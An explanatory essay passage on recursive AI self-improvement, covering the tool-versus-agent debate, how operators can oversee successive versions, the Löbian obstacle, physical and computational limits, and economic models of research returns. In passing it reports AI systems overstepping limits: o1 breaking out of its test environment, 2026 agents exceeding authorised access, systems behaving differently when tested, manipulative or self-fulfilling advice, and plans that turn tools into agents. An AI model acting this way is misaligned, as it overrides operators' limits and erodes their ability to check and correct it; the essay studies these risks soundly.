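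Improving a tool involves both kinds of decision. The weather company might replace its program a few times a year, and it would lose little by discussing each replacement for a week. But each replacement might require thousands of small experiments, and having a person approve every one would hold up the whole project. Drexler's argument gives the company a good reason to keep control of the replacements, but much less reason to control the experiments.

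### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that systems learn better when they can act, and he counts many things as actions. A neural network acts, in his sense, when it chooses which part of an input to devote most of its computation to. A training program acts when it chooses which examples to use next, how much to change the weights, or what experiment to run.

These choices can save a lot of work. In one toy problem he cites, they reduce the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Finding the temperature at which a material cracks is a problem of this kind. To find it to within a thousandth of the possible range, a program needs on the order of a thousand measurements at random temperatures. If the program can choose each temperature, it can test the middle of the remaining range every time and finish in ten measurements, because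 ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

Branwen's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it reached positions that never appeared in the records. Branwen writes that a tool that learns only from a fixed set of records "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps". It gives its best guess from those records, and more records of the same kind may add little.

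This argument applies directly to self-improvement, because AI researchers make the choices on his list every day. They decide what data to collect, how to design a network, how to train it and which experiments to run. Unlike the economic argument, which is about using a finished tool, this one is about how the operator gets the next version. If people keep making all the research choices, their next version may be weaker than that of a competitor who lets the system choose. So the operators who most want a better tool have the strongest reason to let it direct its own improvement.

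Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act and then works as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He also grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. Language models have learned a great deal just by predicting text from fixed collections, which suggests that passive learning can go further than the Go example implies.

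An operator can also get some of the benefit without building much of an agent. A training program that picks the next thousand weather records from an archive acts on its own choices, but it affects nothing outside the computer, and the finished forecaster can still be a tool. The risk is greater when developers train a model by trial and error on long practical tasks, because that training rewards persistence and finding ways around obstacles. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

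Passive training doesn't guarantee a passive system either. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to predict text, but Branwen was struck by how well it could imitate agents. People wrote much of that text while pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well has also learned something about how agents behave.

### Designs that nobody can follow

An operator's approval is useful only if the operator can tell a good proposal from a bad one. *Tools versus agents* gives an example where this is easy. A user asks a tool how to prevent human suffering, and it offers one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal.

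Yudkowsky expected the answers of a very capable tool to be much harder to judge. It might report that a DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, and people would have no way to confirm for themselves that the protein folds as the tool predicts. A proposed redesign of the tool could be even harder to check, because a large neural network contains billions of learned numbers, and an engineer who reads them will learn very little about what the network does.

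Karnofsky answered that people can question the tool, as in his imagined tool version of AIXI. If its plan looks destructive, they change the program and run it again. They carry out the plan by other means only once it looks safe and desirable. After enough good results, they might automate more of the process. He compared this with Google Maps. He couldn't have understood a printout of its calculations, but the map shows him where the route goes and helps him see why.

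Yudkowsky's objection that something has to select what the user sees still applies when the user can question the tool. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The system may not mention this loss if it has no information that the music is valuable, but if it reports every effect, the user will never finish reading.

He also doubted that other software was as easy to explain as Google Maps. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict people's film ratings, combined 107 different algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good displays for understanding its recommendations, but neither man knew whether they did.

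But an operator can reject a design without understanding it. The weather company can hold back a year of records, test the old and new programs on them, and reject the new one if its forecasts are worse. Drexler points out that people can also limit a system they don't understand by controlling its inputs. Information that the system never receives, in training or in use, won't appear in its answers unless the system can infer it. For example, a forecaster that has only ever received temperature and pressure readings can't work out how to flatter its reviewers.

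These checks are harder to apply to a general tool that designs software, because its broad knowledge may include how people test software. The tests also cover only what somebody thought to measure. If the company simply trusts the old version's account of the new one, the system still fits the definition of a tool, but the company no longer makes any real decision about it. Branwen expects people to gradually come to rely on such accounts, because the more they trust a tool, the less they check its answers.

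### What a strong search might return

Apart from the comprehension problem, where the operator can't judge a good answer, the best answer may be to turn the tool into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) considers a tool that must find the best plan for reaching a goal with its controller's resources, such as money, energy and social influence. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more useful than all the others. For almost any goal, the best plan could therefore be to make the AI an agent that pursues it.

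This might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a long list of steps that has this effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice. A commenter on the essay objected that if someone tells a tool to do a particular job and then stop, it will stop. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains.

The same could happen when the weather company asks for a better forecaster. A program that could launch weather balloons wherever its forecasts were most uncertain would probably beat one that was limited to existing measurements. If the company asks for the most accurate forecaster of any kind, a thorough search may well return the program that launches balloons. The company can require a design that only reads a fixed set of data, but the more general the request, the harder it is to anticipate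 everything it must rule out.

An answer can also change the world without anyone building an agent. A reader in the 2012 debate imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will soon die, whatever anyone does, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which fulfils the prediction and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky used a version of this example to show what can go wrong when a system chooses its answers for their accuracy.

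A program that only answers questions may still make self-fulfilling predictions, depending on how it selects its answers. Suppose a bank has a 95% chance of surviving the week if nobody makes a prediction about it. If a trusted program announces that the bank will fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 99%. A program that picks the announcement most likely to come true will therefore announce the failure. A program that predicts what would happen without any announcement, as Bengio's group proposes for its Scientist AI, will predict that the bank survives.

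Repeated improvement could favour the first program by accident. If the evaluator compares published forecasts with later events, a version that makes its own forecasts come true will score better, and the operator may adopt it without knowing why it scored well.

Drexler proposes a way to stop a tool from manipulating the people it advises. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to a client who follows it, but has only a 50% chance of being accepted. Plan B is worth 6 and has a 95% chance. If a rejected plan is worth nothing, the expected values are 5 for A and 5.7 for B. A system that maximises expected results will recommend B, or describe A misleadingly so that the client accepts it. Under Drexler's proposal, the system would assume that the client follows the advice and choose the plan with the best outcome. It would recommend A because 10 is more than 6, and being more persuasive would not raise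 either value.

This answers the worry about persuasion, but not the one about plans that create agents. The plan "turn this program into an agent" might score highest because its score is based on what would happen if somebody carried it out. Drexler relies on the people and systems that assess the options to avoid harmful ones. He also warns that when developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may win over the most useful.

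### Passing on a purpose

If a system helps choose its successors, somebody needs to know that they will serve the same purpose. The strictest guarantee would be a mathematical proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 paper on this problem by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor.

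The difficulty with proof arises as follows:

1. System A takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T.
2. A considers building system B, which is better at finding proofs but follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. A can't check all of B's future actions one by one, because B will find proofs that A would miss. A therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever B proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
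4. Since B uses T, this means proving within T that T's own proofs of safety can be trusted.
5. Löb's theorem, which the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that this is impossible for any useful T. According to the theorem, if T can prove "if T proves statement P, then P is true", T can also prove P. With a guarantee covering every action, T could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

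This is the Löbian obstacle. A can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, if T is strong enough to prove those axioms reliable. But that successor could only approve one with still weaker axioms, and so on. A series of improvements needs successors whose reasoning is at least as strong as their predecessors', and a system that requires this kind of proof has trouble certifying them.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would preserve their goals. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. They study versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned about its situation.

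An outside operator can also avoid the obstacle by testing the successor instead of proving it safe. The weather company can compare its new program's forecasts with the weather, and Löb's theorem has no bearing on that comparison. But tests provide only evidence, so the company can't be certain the program is safe. If a program passes all of 300 randomly chosen tests, the company can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, which could still mean thousands of failures in a million uses. A system that can tell when people are testing it might also behave differently afterwards.

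Small risks add up over many versions. Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of departing from the original purpose without anyone noticing. After 100 versions, the chance that none has done so is only 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero. An endless series has any chance of keeping its purpose only if the risk shrinks fast enough for the sum over all versions to be finite. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each version, the chance that any version departs unnoticed stays below 2%. The operator's tests would have to improve faster than the system becomes harder to test. This calculation leaves out departures that the operator notices, because the operator can undo those by going back to an earlier version.

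### Keeping the tasks bounded

Drexler's broader answer to these objections is to picture AI as separate services with bounded tasks. One of his examples is an AI system that helps engineers design a product. One part asks the engineers what they want, and another turns their answers into technical specifications. A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores the results, and the system stores useful designs in a library. No part has the task of improving its own structure or bringing about some state of the world.

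Improving one of these services can also be a bounded task. The weather company, for example, could ask for a program that makes fewer errors on a given set of records within a set limit on computing power. Drexler argues that strong optimisation then helps to keep the program a tool, because anything that doesn't serve the task wastes time and memory. He writes that such components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". People can also monitor which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help making nerve poisons could set off a warning.

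Drexler also argues that AI systems good enough to improve AI should arrive before systems capable of seizing power, because a self-improving system would need the first ability to gain the second. Developers could therefore use AI's ability to improve AI in an open research process, where they can inspect and replace the parts, and would have little reason to confine it to a single agent. He thinks this process could keep raising AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound". If he is right, a collection of tools could continue to improve for as long as any agent could.

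His case is strongest when the task has clear limits. A translation job ends when the document is translated, and a program that spends time on anything else will translate more slowly. "Run our weather business as profitably as possible" has no such limits, and raising money, gaining influence and acquiring more computers would all count as work on the task. An operator could divide that job into smaller ones and have people decide how they fit together, but would then face the delays that Branwen describes.

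Drexler also shows only that developers can keep their systems as tools, not that all of them will. He acknowledges that the same development services could build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### From assistants to agents

The market in 2026 supports Branwen's economic argument. The leading AI companies still sell assistants that answer questions, but they also sell agents that can work on a job for hours. A programmer can ask an agent to fix a bug in a large program, and the agent will search the code, make changes, run tests and correct its own mistakes before the programmer looks at the result. The simplest explanation, given in *If Anyone Builds It*, is that companies build agents because their users want them.

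The same model can often serve as either a tool or an agent. In a chat window it suggests code, and in a harness that lets it use a computer it also runs the code. Karnofsky was therefore right that developers can separate working out an action from carrying it out. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, because developers only have to add the second step.

Many of these agents also resemble Drexler's services, since they receive a particular job and stop when they finish it. But some agents given limited tasks in 2026 went beyond what their operators had authorised. Operators therefore need to restrict which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach, as well as tell it where its job ends.

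A company can still use a model only for advice. The weather company can let its program suggest improvements and have its engineers decide on each one. But it must make that choice again with each new version, and the choice puts it at a greater disadvantage as the program gets faster and competitors let their agents do the work.

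## What unlimited improvement would mean, and the limits theory sets

An improvement process can be unlimited in three ways. It may have no scheduled end, so that every version leads to a better one. The AI's capability may pass every level given enough time, which is the strict meaning of unlimited self-improvement. Or its capability may become infinite by a particular date.

A recursive process doesn't guarantee any of these. Suppose each version of a program is twice as good at finding improvements as the one before. How much the program improves still depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. In this table, the first version scores 10 on a capability measure with no maximum, and the first improvement adds 5.

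| How hard improvements are to find | Scores of successive versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four times harder each round, and none left after two rounds | 10, 15, 17.5, 17.5, … | The program stops improving |
| Four times harder each round | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | It improves forever but never reaches 20 |
| Twice as hard each round | 10, 15, 20, 25, … | It passes every level |
| No harder | 10, 15, 25, 45, … | It passes every level, in larger and larger steps |

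If each round takes a year, every score in the table is finite at every date. For a score to become infinite, the rounds also have to get shorter. In the earlier example without human review, the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into 16 weeks. Even a program that gains 5 points per round would then have an infinite score by week 16.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) uses a stronger definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires the improvements to grow over time. The definition doesn't show that such a program is possible, and he knew of no working example at the time. He also reports an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that if each AI can produce a slightly more capable one, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. Chalmers assumes that an increase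 in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system, and we can't determine whether this is true by logic alone.

### Infinite capability in finite time

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out when capability could become infinite by some date, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. In the simplest case, capability *I* grows at the rate

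d*I*/d*t* = *a* × *I*ᵖ

where *a* is a constant and *p* describes how strongly growth depends on the capability already reached. If *p* is 1, doubling capability doubles the growth rate. If *p* is 2, doubling capability quadruples it. Blow-up happens if *p* stays above 1 and can't happen if *p* is 1 or less.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and *a* is 0.1 per year. With *p* = ½, capability reaches 2.25 after 10 years and 36 after 100. With *p* = 1, it reaches about 2.7 after 10 years and 22,000 after 100. With *p* = 2, it becomes infinite at the end of year 10. Capability has no ceiling in any of these cases, so ruling out blow-up doesn't rule out unlimited improvement.

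A more general test, the Osgood condition, adds up the time needed to climb through each level of capability. If the total is infinite, capability stays finite at every date. Jafari and colleagues use this test to ask whether a limit on electricity, memory or bandwidth would prevent blow-up. Such a limit caps how much information a data centre can process each second. But the rate of improvement also depends on how much the system gains from that processing, and a more capable system may gain more. If this yield grows no faster than capability, a power cap rules out blow-up. If it grows with the square of capability, blow-up is still possible in the model, even with a fixed supply of electricity. A power cap is therefore a guarantee only if we know how the yield behaves at levels of capability that no system has reached, and we can't learn that from records of past progress.

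The paper's proposed scale for capability measures how close a system's errors on a set of tasks have come to the lowest possible error. A perfect system therefore has a finite score, and capability on this scale can't become infinite, just as the weather company's program can't be right more than 90% of the time. This creates another problem, because blow-up makes sense only on a scale with no top score.

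### Physical limits

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a simple arithmetic operation, more than 200 million times as much. The real gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits, but it still leaves plenty of room for improvement. Yampolskiy cites other limits that come from the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity. He concludes that intelligence has a definite upper limit, but that present machines are far below it.

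Finite memory also limits self-improvement. A machine with one gigabyte of memory can hold only finitely many programs. If each version has to score higher than the last on the same test, the series cannot repeat a program, so it must end. However, the number of possible programs has about 2.4 billion digits, so this limit has almost no practical importance.

To improve forever, a system would have to keep adding memory. Physics limits how much information a region can hold, given its size and energy. Even a system that expanded in every direction at the speed of light would fill only a finite region by any given date, and could hold only a finite amount of information. Its capability would also be finite, on any measure that gives each program a finite score. This rules out infinite capability in finite time for real machines, whatever value of *p* fits their earlier growth. Whether capability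 could pass every level, given unlimited time, depends on how much matter and energy the system could eventually reach.

### Problems that stay hard

Programs can already do some tasks as well as possible. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so a program can play it perfectly, and more intelligence would not improve its play. Other problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

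There are also problems that a program can solve in principle but not in any reasonable time. Suppose the best method for planning a delivery route takes 2ⁿ steps for *n* stops. A computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more stops in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Yampolskiy argues that progress on problems like this will come from more hardware, not more intelligence.

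His argument assumes that no fast method exists, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It also applies only to exact answers in the hardest cases. A delivery company rarely needs the shortest possible route, and a clever program may take only seconds to find one that is nearly as short. Nobody has solved chess, but programs play it far better than any person. Complexity theory shows that no intelligence can solve every problem, but it doesn't show that designing a better AI is too hard.

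### What a sealed program can gain

Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist, wanted a model of programs that improve without any outside test to select the better ones or any outside information about how to improve (Mahoney 2008, *Is there a model for RSI?*). In the model he went on to develop, as Yampolskiy describes it, a goal is a rule that gives every output a number. Roughly speaking, one program improves on another if both pursue the same goal and the first gets better results in the same running time. In a self-improving series, each program writes the next one, which improves on it.

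Mahoney proved that the algorithmic complexity of the *n*th program in the series grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce something, and it measures how much information the thing contains. Anyone who has the first program can produce the *n*th by letting the series run, so the first program and the number *n* are enough to describe the *n*th. Writing one million in binary takes 20 digits, so the millionth program contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first, plus a small fixed amount for the instructions.

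Yampolskiy infers that such a series could gain very little knowledge in practice. This is right if knowledge means information about the outside world. A weather program that receives no new data could rewrite itself a million times and still have no information about whether it rained yesterday. But a program can become more capable without gaining much information in this sense. A table of the best move in every chess position has low complexity, because a short program containing the rules could produce it by trying every possible game. That program would take far too long to run, but a player with the table would never make a mistake.

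Yampolskiy also gives a broader argument against self-improvement. If a program that can't solve a problem can rewrite itself into one that can, then the rewriting is part of how the original program solves the problem, so it could solve the problem all along. A comment under *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a similar argument by pointing out that the new program may run much faster than the old one could simulate it. This is a strong reply, because it matters to an operator whether an answer takes a second or a thousand years.

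The bound on information assumes that nothing enters the system after the start. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney confirms that this is what he means by recursive self-improvement, and that he therefore excludes machine learning, evolution and human education. He also concedes that under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program that gets better results when it runs for longer. His result doesn't apply to a tool whose operator keeps giving it data, since one day of new weather readings can contain more information than a million rewrites could add.

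### Improvement by proof

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program for solving problems, which may be a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs.
2. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own software, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which includes the cost of computing time.
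3. The proof searcher looks for a change to the software, together with a proof that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. It can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it will keep searching and may find a better change later. A proof that a change is better than leaving the software alone therefore also shows that making the change now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. It is the best choice given the machine's axioms, utility function and method of search, but it may not produce the best possible program. If the axioms describe the weather wrongly, the machine may correctly prove from them that a change is an improvement and still end up with worse forecasts.

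The machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and some of these may be about useful changes. Other proofs exist but are too long to find in the time available. Schmidhuber expects that it will sometimes be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worthwhile. Proving that a new way of using satellite pictures will improve forecasts would be much harder, because the axioms would have to describe the atmosphere well enough for the proof. As with the Löbian obstacle, an operator can avoid this problem by testing changes instead of proving that they help.

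The Gödel machine's guarantee doesn't imply endless improvement either. Schmidhuber describes environments where the best strategy is to repeat one simple action as quickly as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software to increase its reward, including the proof searcher it needs to find further improvements.

Another possible obstacle is that a program may be unable to model itself. Yampolskiy argues that a complete model would fill the program's entire memory and leave no room to record the results. Any extra memory would become part of the program, and the model would have to include it too. But Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can obtain a complete description of its own code and use it in a calculation. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the theorem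 to construct self-improving programs that are equivalent, in a sense it defines, to the Gödel machine. A program may still need more time or memory to simulate itself than it has, but it can often improve one part without simulating the whole.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. This resembles Rice's theorem, which implies that no test can tell, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a particular way. However, a system doesn't need to judge every possible change. It can consider only those it can test, although it may miss some good ones.

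### Learning without outside information

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers how far an AI could improve in a closed system that receives no new information. An outside observer measures the AI's performance, but the AI never receives these measurements, so it has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward or an automated critic.

Schaul gives three conditions for this to work. The feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what the observer wants, the AI must keep generating experience that covers everything the observer cares about, and it must have enough memory and computing power. He expects growing computing power to meet the third condition, but he thinks feedback and coverage limit what is possible even in principle.

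One of his examples is an AI that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The system contains a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The AI earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the collection, and it can prove other results to use as steps. These results help it prove harder statements, and it may eventually prove the hypothesis. The proof checker stays reliable however clever the AI becomes. Coverage is harder to achieve, because the AI might prove thousands of easy statements without finding an approach that leads to the hypothesis.

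Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem. In other subjects, the critic might be a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. As the AI improves, it may find answers that the critic scores highly but people would dislike. The AI can correct its behaviour when its score falls, but the closed system has no way to correct the critic when it scores answers wrongly.

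Schaul suggests having the AI play many narrow "language games", each with its own reliable scoring rule. A separate critic would decide which games are worth playing. He thinks choosing games is easier than judging every answer, because the critic can wait to see what the AI learns from a game. The critic would still have to stay aligned with the observer, and he says that nobody yet has a proven method for a closed system of this kind.

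He calls his conditions necessary, but he also claims that an AI that meets them can master any capability. His argument supports the first claim better than the second, because it relies on the success of large-scale trial-and-error learning rather than a proof.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) examines a simpler closed loop, in which a language model generates text and its successor trains on that text. A successor that imitates the model perfectly is no better than the model. In practice, the successor learns from a limited sample and may miss some of what the model can generate. Suppose a model uses a certain word once in every 1,000 words, on average, and its successor trains on 1,000 words chosen independently. The word has a 37% chance of never appearing in that sample. The successor may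 then never use the word, in which case later versions trained in the same way can't recover it. Researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse.

Zenil and colleagues don't claim that training a model on its own output always makes it worse. The new version may be better or worse, but the loop contains no information about which. Outside information can steer the changes towards improvement, and even a shrinking amount may be enough. In their simplest model, each version is a mixture of the previous version and the correct distribution. If the correct distribution makes up 10% of the mixture, the new version has 10% less error than the previous one. If its shares in successive versions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error approaches zero, even though the shares do too. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too quickly, and half of the original error remains forever.

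The outside signal can come from instruments, experiments or a proof checker, without human help. The paper's subtitle says that self-improvement and the singularity are "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, by which it means building and testing explicit programs, equations or other models of how something works. A neural network that does this also counts, and the paper names Fable and Astra as systems from leading developers that already include such methods. The argument is therefore strong for a model that only learns to imitate itself, but much weaker for current systems that test their work.

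### What an operator can add

Unlike Schaul's outside observer, the company operating the weather program can change the tests if the program does well on them but badly in real storms. It can also collect new measurements, so Mahoney's bound doesn't apply, and keep raising the memory limit by buying more computers. In theory, a tool can therefore keep improving for as long as its operator can supply what it needs, up to the limits of physics.

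A sealed system can do well in mathematics, where it can contain a reliable proof checker and work out the consequences of its axioms. In subjects that depend on facts about the world, it will fall behind a tool that keeps receiving new data. An agent that ran its own experiments would have the same advantage as the tool, because the advantage comes from outside information.

The operator can also replace a test once the tool has reached the top score. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, which levels off, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the standard it is trying to meet. A third possibility is that a company keeps setting harder tests, so the standard can keep rising without the tool choosing it.

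For this to work, the operator needs tests that can still show whether a new version is better or worse. Yampolskiy points out that nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level. This matters less when answers are easy to check, as weather forecasts are. But if the weather company asks for a twenty-year business strategy, it may have to wait twenty years to find out whether the new version gave better advice than the old one.

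## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

As an AI gets better at research, it should find improvements faster. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones are likely to be harder. Progress will speed up or slow down depending on which effect is stronger. Economists have long asked the same question about human research, and we can use their standard growth model to identify what we would have to measure to answer it for AI.

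### A model of software progress

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software efficiency, *A*. When *A* doubles, a developer can train an equally good AI model with half the computing power. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is more than nine doublings.

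In the model, efficiency grows at the proportional rate

*R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *R* is research input, meaning researchers and the computers they use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how well people can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, it takes four times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research input can achieve.

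Suppose β is 1 and a laboratory never hires anyone or buys another chip. If efficiency doubles from 1 to 2 in the first year, it rises to 3 in the second and 4 in the third. Efficiency eventually passes every level, but the tenth doubling, to 1,024, comes after 1,023 years.

To keep efficiency growing at a steady percentage rate, the laboratory has to keep increasing its research input, so that *R*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times each time research input doubles. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. If *r* is 0.8 and the laboratory doubles its research input every year, efficiency doubles 0.8 times a year.

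### When AI does all the research

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If better software reduces the computing power needed to run the AI as well as to train it, doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research input then rises in proportion to efficiency, so we can replace *R* with *A* in the formula, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, or equivalently *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up growth.

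The next table shows how long each doubling takes if β is 1 and the first takes 12 months.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| First 10 together | about 70 months | 120 months | about 242 months |
| First 20 together | about 87 months | 240 months | about 101 years |

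At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 12 / (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months, and efficiency would be infinite at that point.

The formula has to fail before then, because it includes no minimum amount of computation for training a good model, and there must be one. The 44th doubling would take less than a day, and after it a training run that originally needed 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs in 2023, would need fewer than 10¹², which a laptop could do in seconds.

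The time each round of self-improvement takes also matters. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. He argues that this makes infinite growth harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, a quantity that squares itself every month goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and 100 million, but it is finite in every month.

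The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but not by how much. Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but at *r* = 1.2 it also makes λ 1.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. Economists usually expect less than a doubling. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is still 1.2, but ten doublings take about 90 months and the infinite point moves from month 93 to month 179. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, the economist Phil Trammell focused on the limits on parallel work and argued that they could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

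The value of *r* also doesn't determine whether improvement is unlimited. In the model, efficiency grows past any level even at *r* = 0.8, because the formula has no upper limit. A long series of improvements is slow if *r* is below 1, and fast if *r* is above 1, until it reaches a limit that the formula leaves out.

### Estimates of r

In most industries, ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research effort. Studies of software, including AI, have found the same. So with a fixed amount of research, each improvement makes the next one harder. The question is whether each improvement makes enough extra research possible to compensate.

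In 2024, Epoch AI published estimates of *r* for several kinds of software. It estimated an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep public records of their tests. For computer vision, it estimated about 1.4 by comparing growth in research effort with the fall in the computing power needed to train a system that recognises images.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, drew on these figures in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and thought it plausible that *r* is above 1 for AI software. In a second Forethought paper that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. This range covers almost every outcome. Under the table's assumptions, ten doublings take about 122 years at 0.4, while at 3.6 efficiency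 in theory becomes infinite in just over 14 months.

The 2026 estimate from Cunningham and colleagues is simpler. If growth has been fairly steady, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They take efficiency to be tripling every year, based on a 2024 study of language models. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold, so they assume research input is tripling too. That makes *r* equal to 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

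That coincidence is weak evidence, because other estimates of yearly growth in efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, when researchers count every stage of development. If research input triples each year, these give an *r* of about 0.4 and 2.1. Research input is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input is now growing much faster than before, *r* is lower than 1 unless efficiency growth has sped up as well.

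Jafari and colleagues propose that laboratories continuously estimate the strength of the feedback by checking their own records for how the rate of improvement changes as capability rises. When β is 1, their exponent *p* equals *r*. Such records would show whether a loop had begun to accelerate, but not how long the acceleration would last.

Estimates that count only researchers also leave out the growth in the researchers' supply of chips. If the chips contributed to progress, these estimates attribute that contribution to the researchers. A laboratory that suddenly acquired a million AI researchers and no extra chips would then make less progress than the historical *r* implies.

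### Whether chips limit research

AI researchers have to test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. In 2024, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a laboratory has a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers may spend their time waiting for chips.

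Economists describe this with a formula in which two inputs partly replace each other:

*R* = [*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *E*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *L* is research labour, human or artificial, *E* is the computing power available for experiments, and *a* is the weight on labour. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily a laboratory can substitute one input for the other. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks to zero as *L* grows without limit, and research input *R* approaches (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ) × *E*. Adding researchers cannot raise *R* above this fixed multiple of the computing power.

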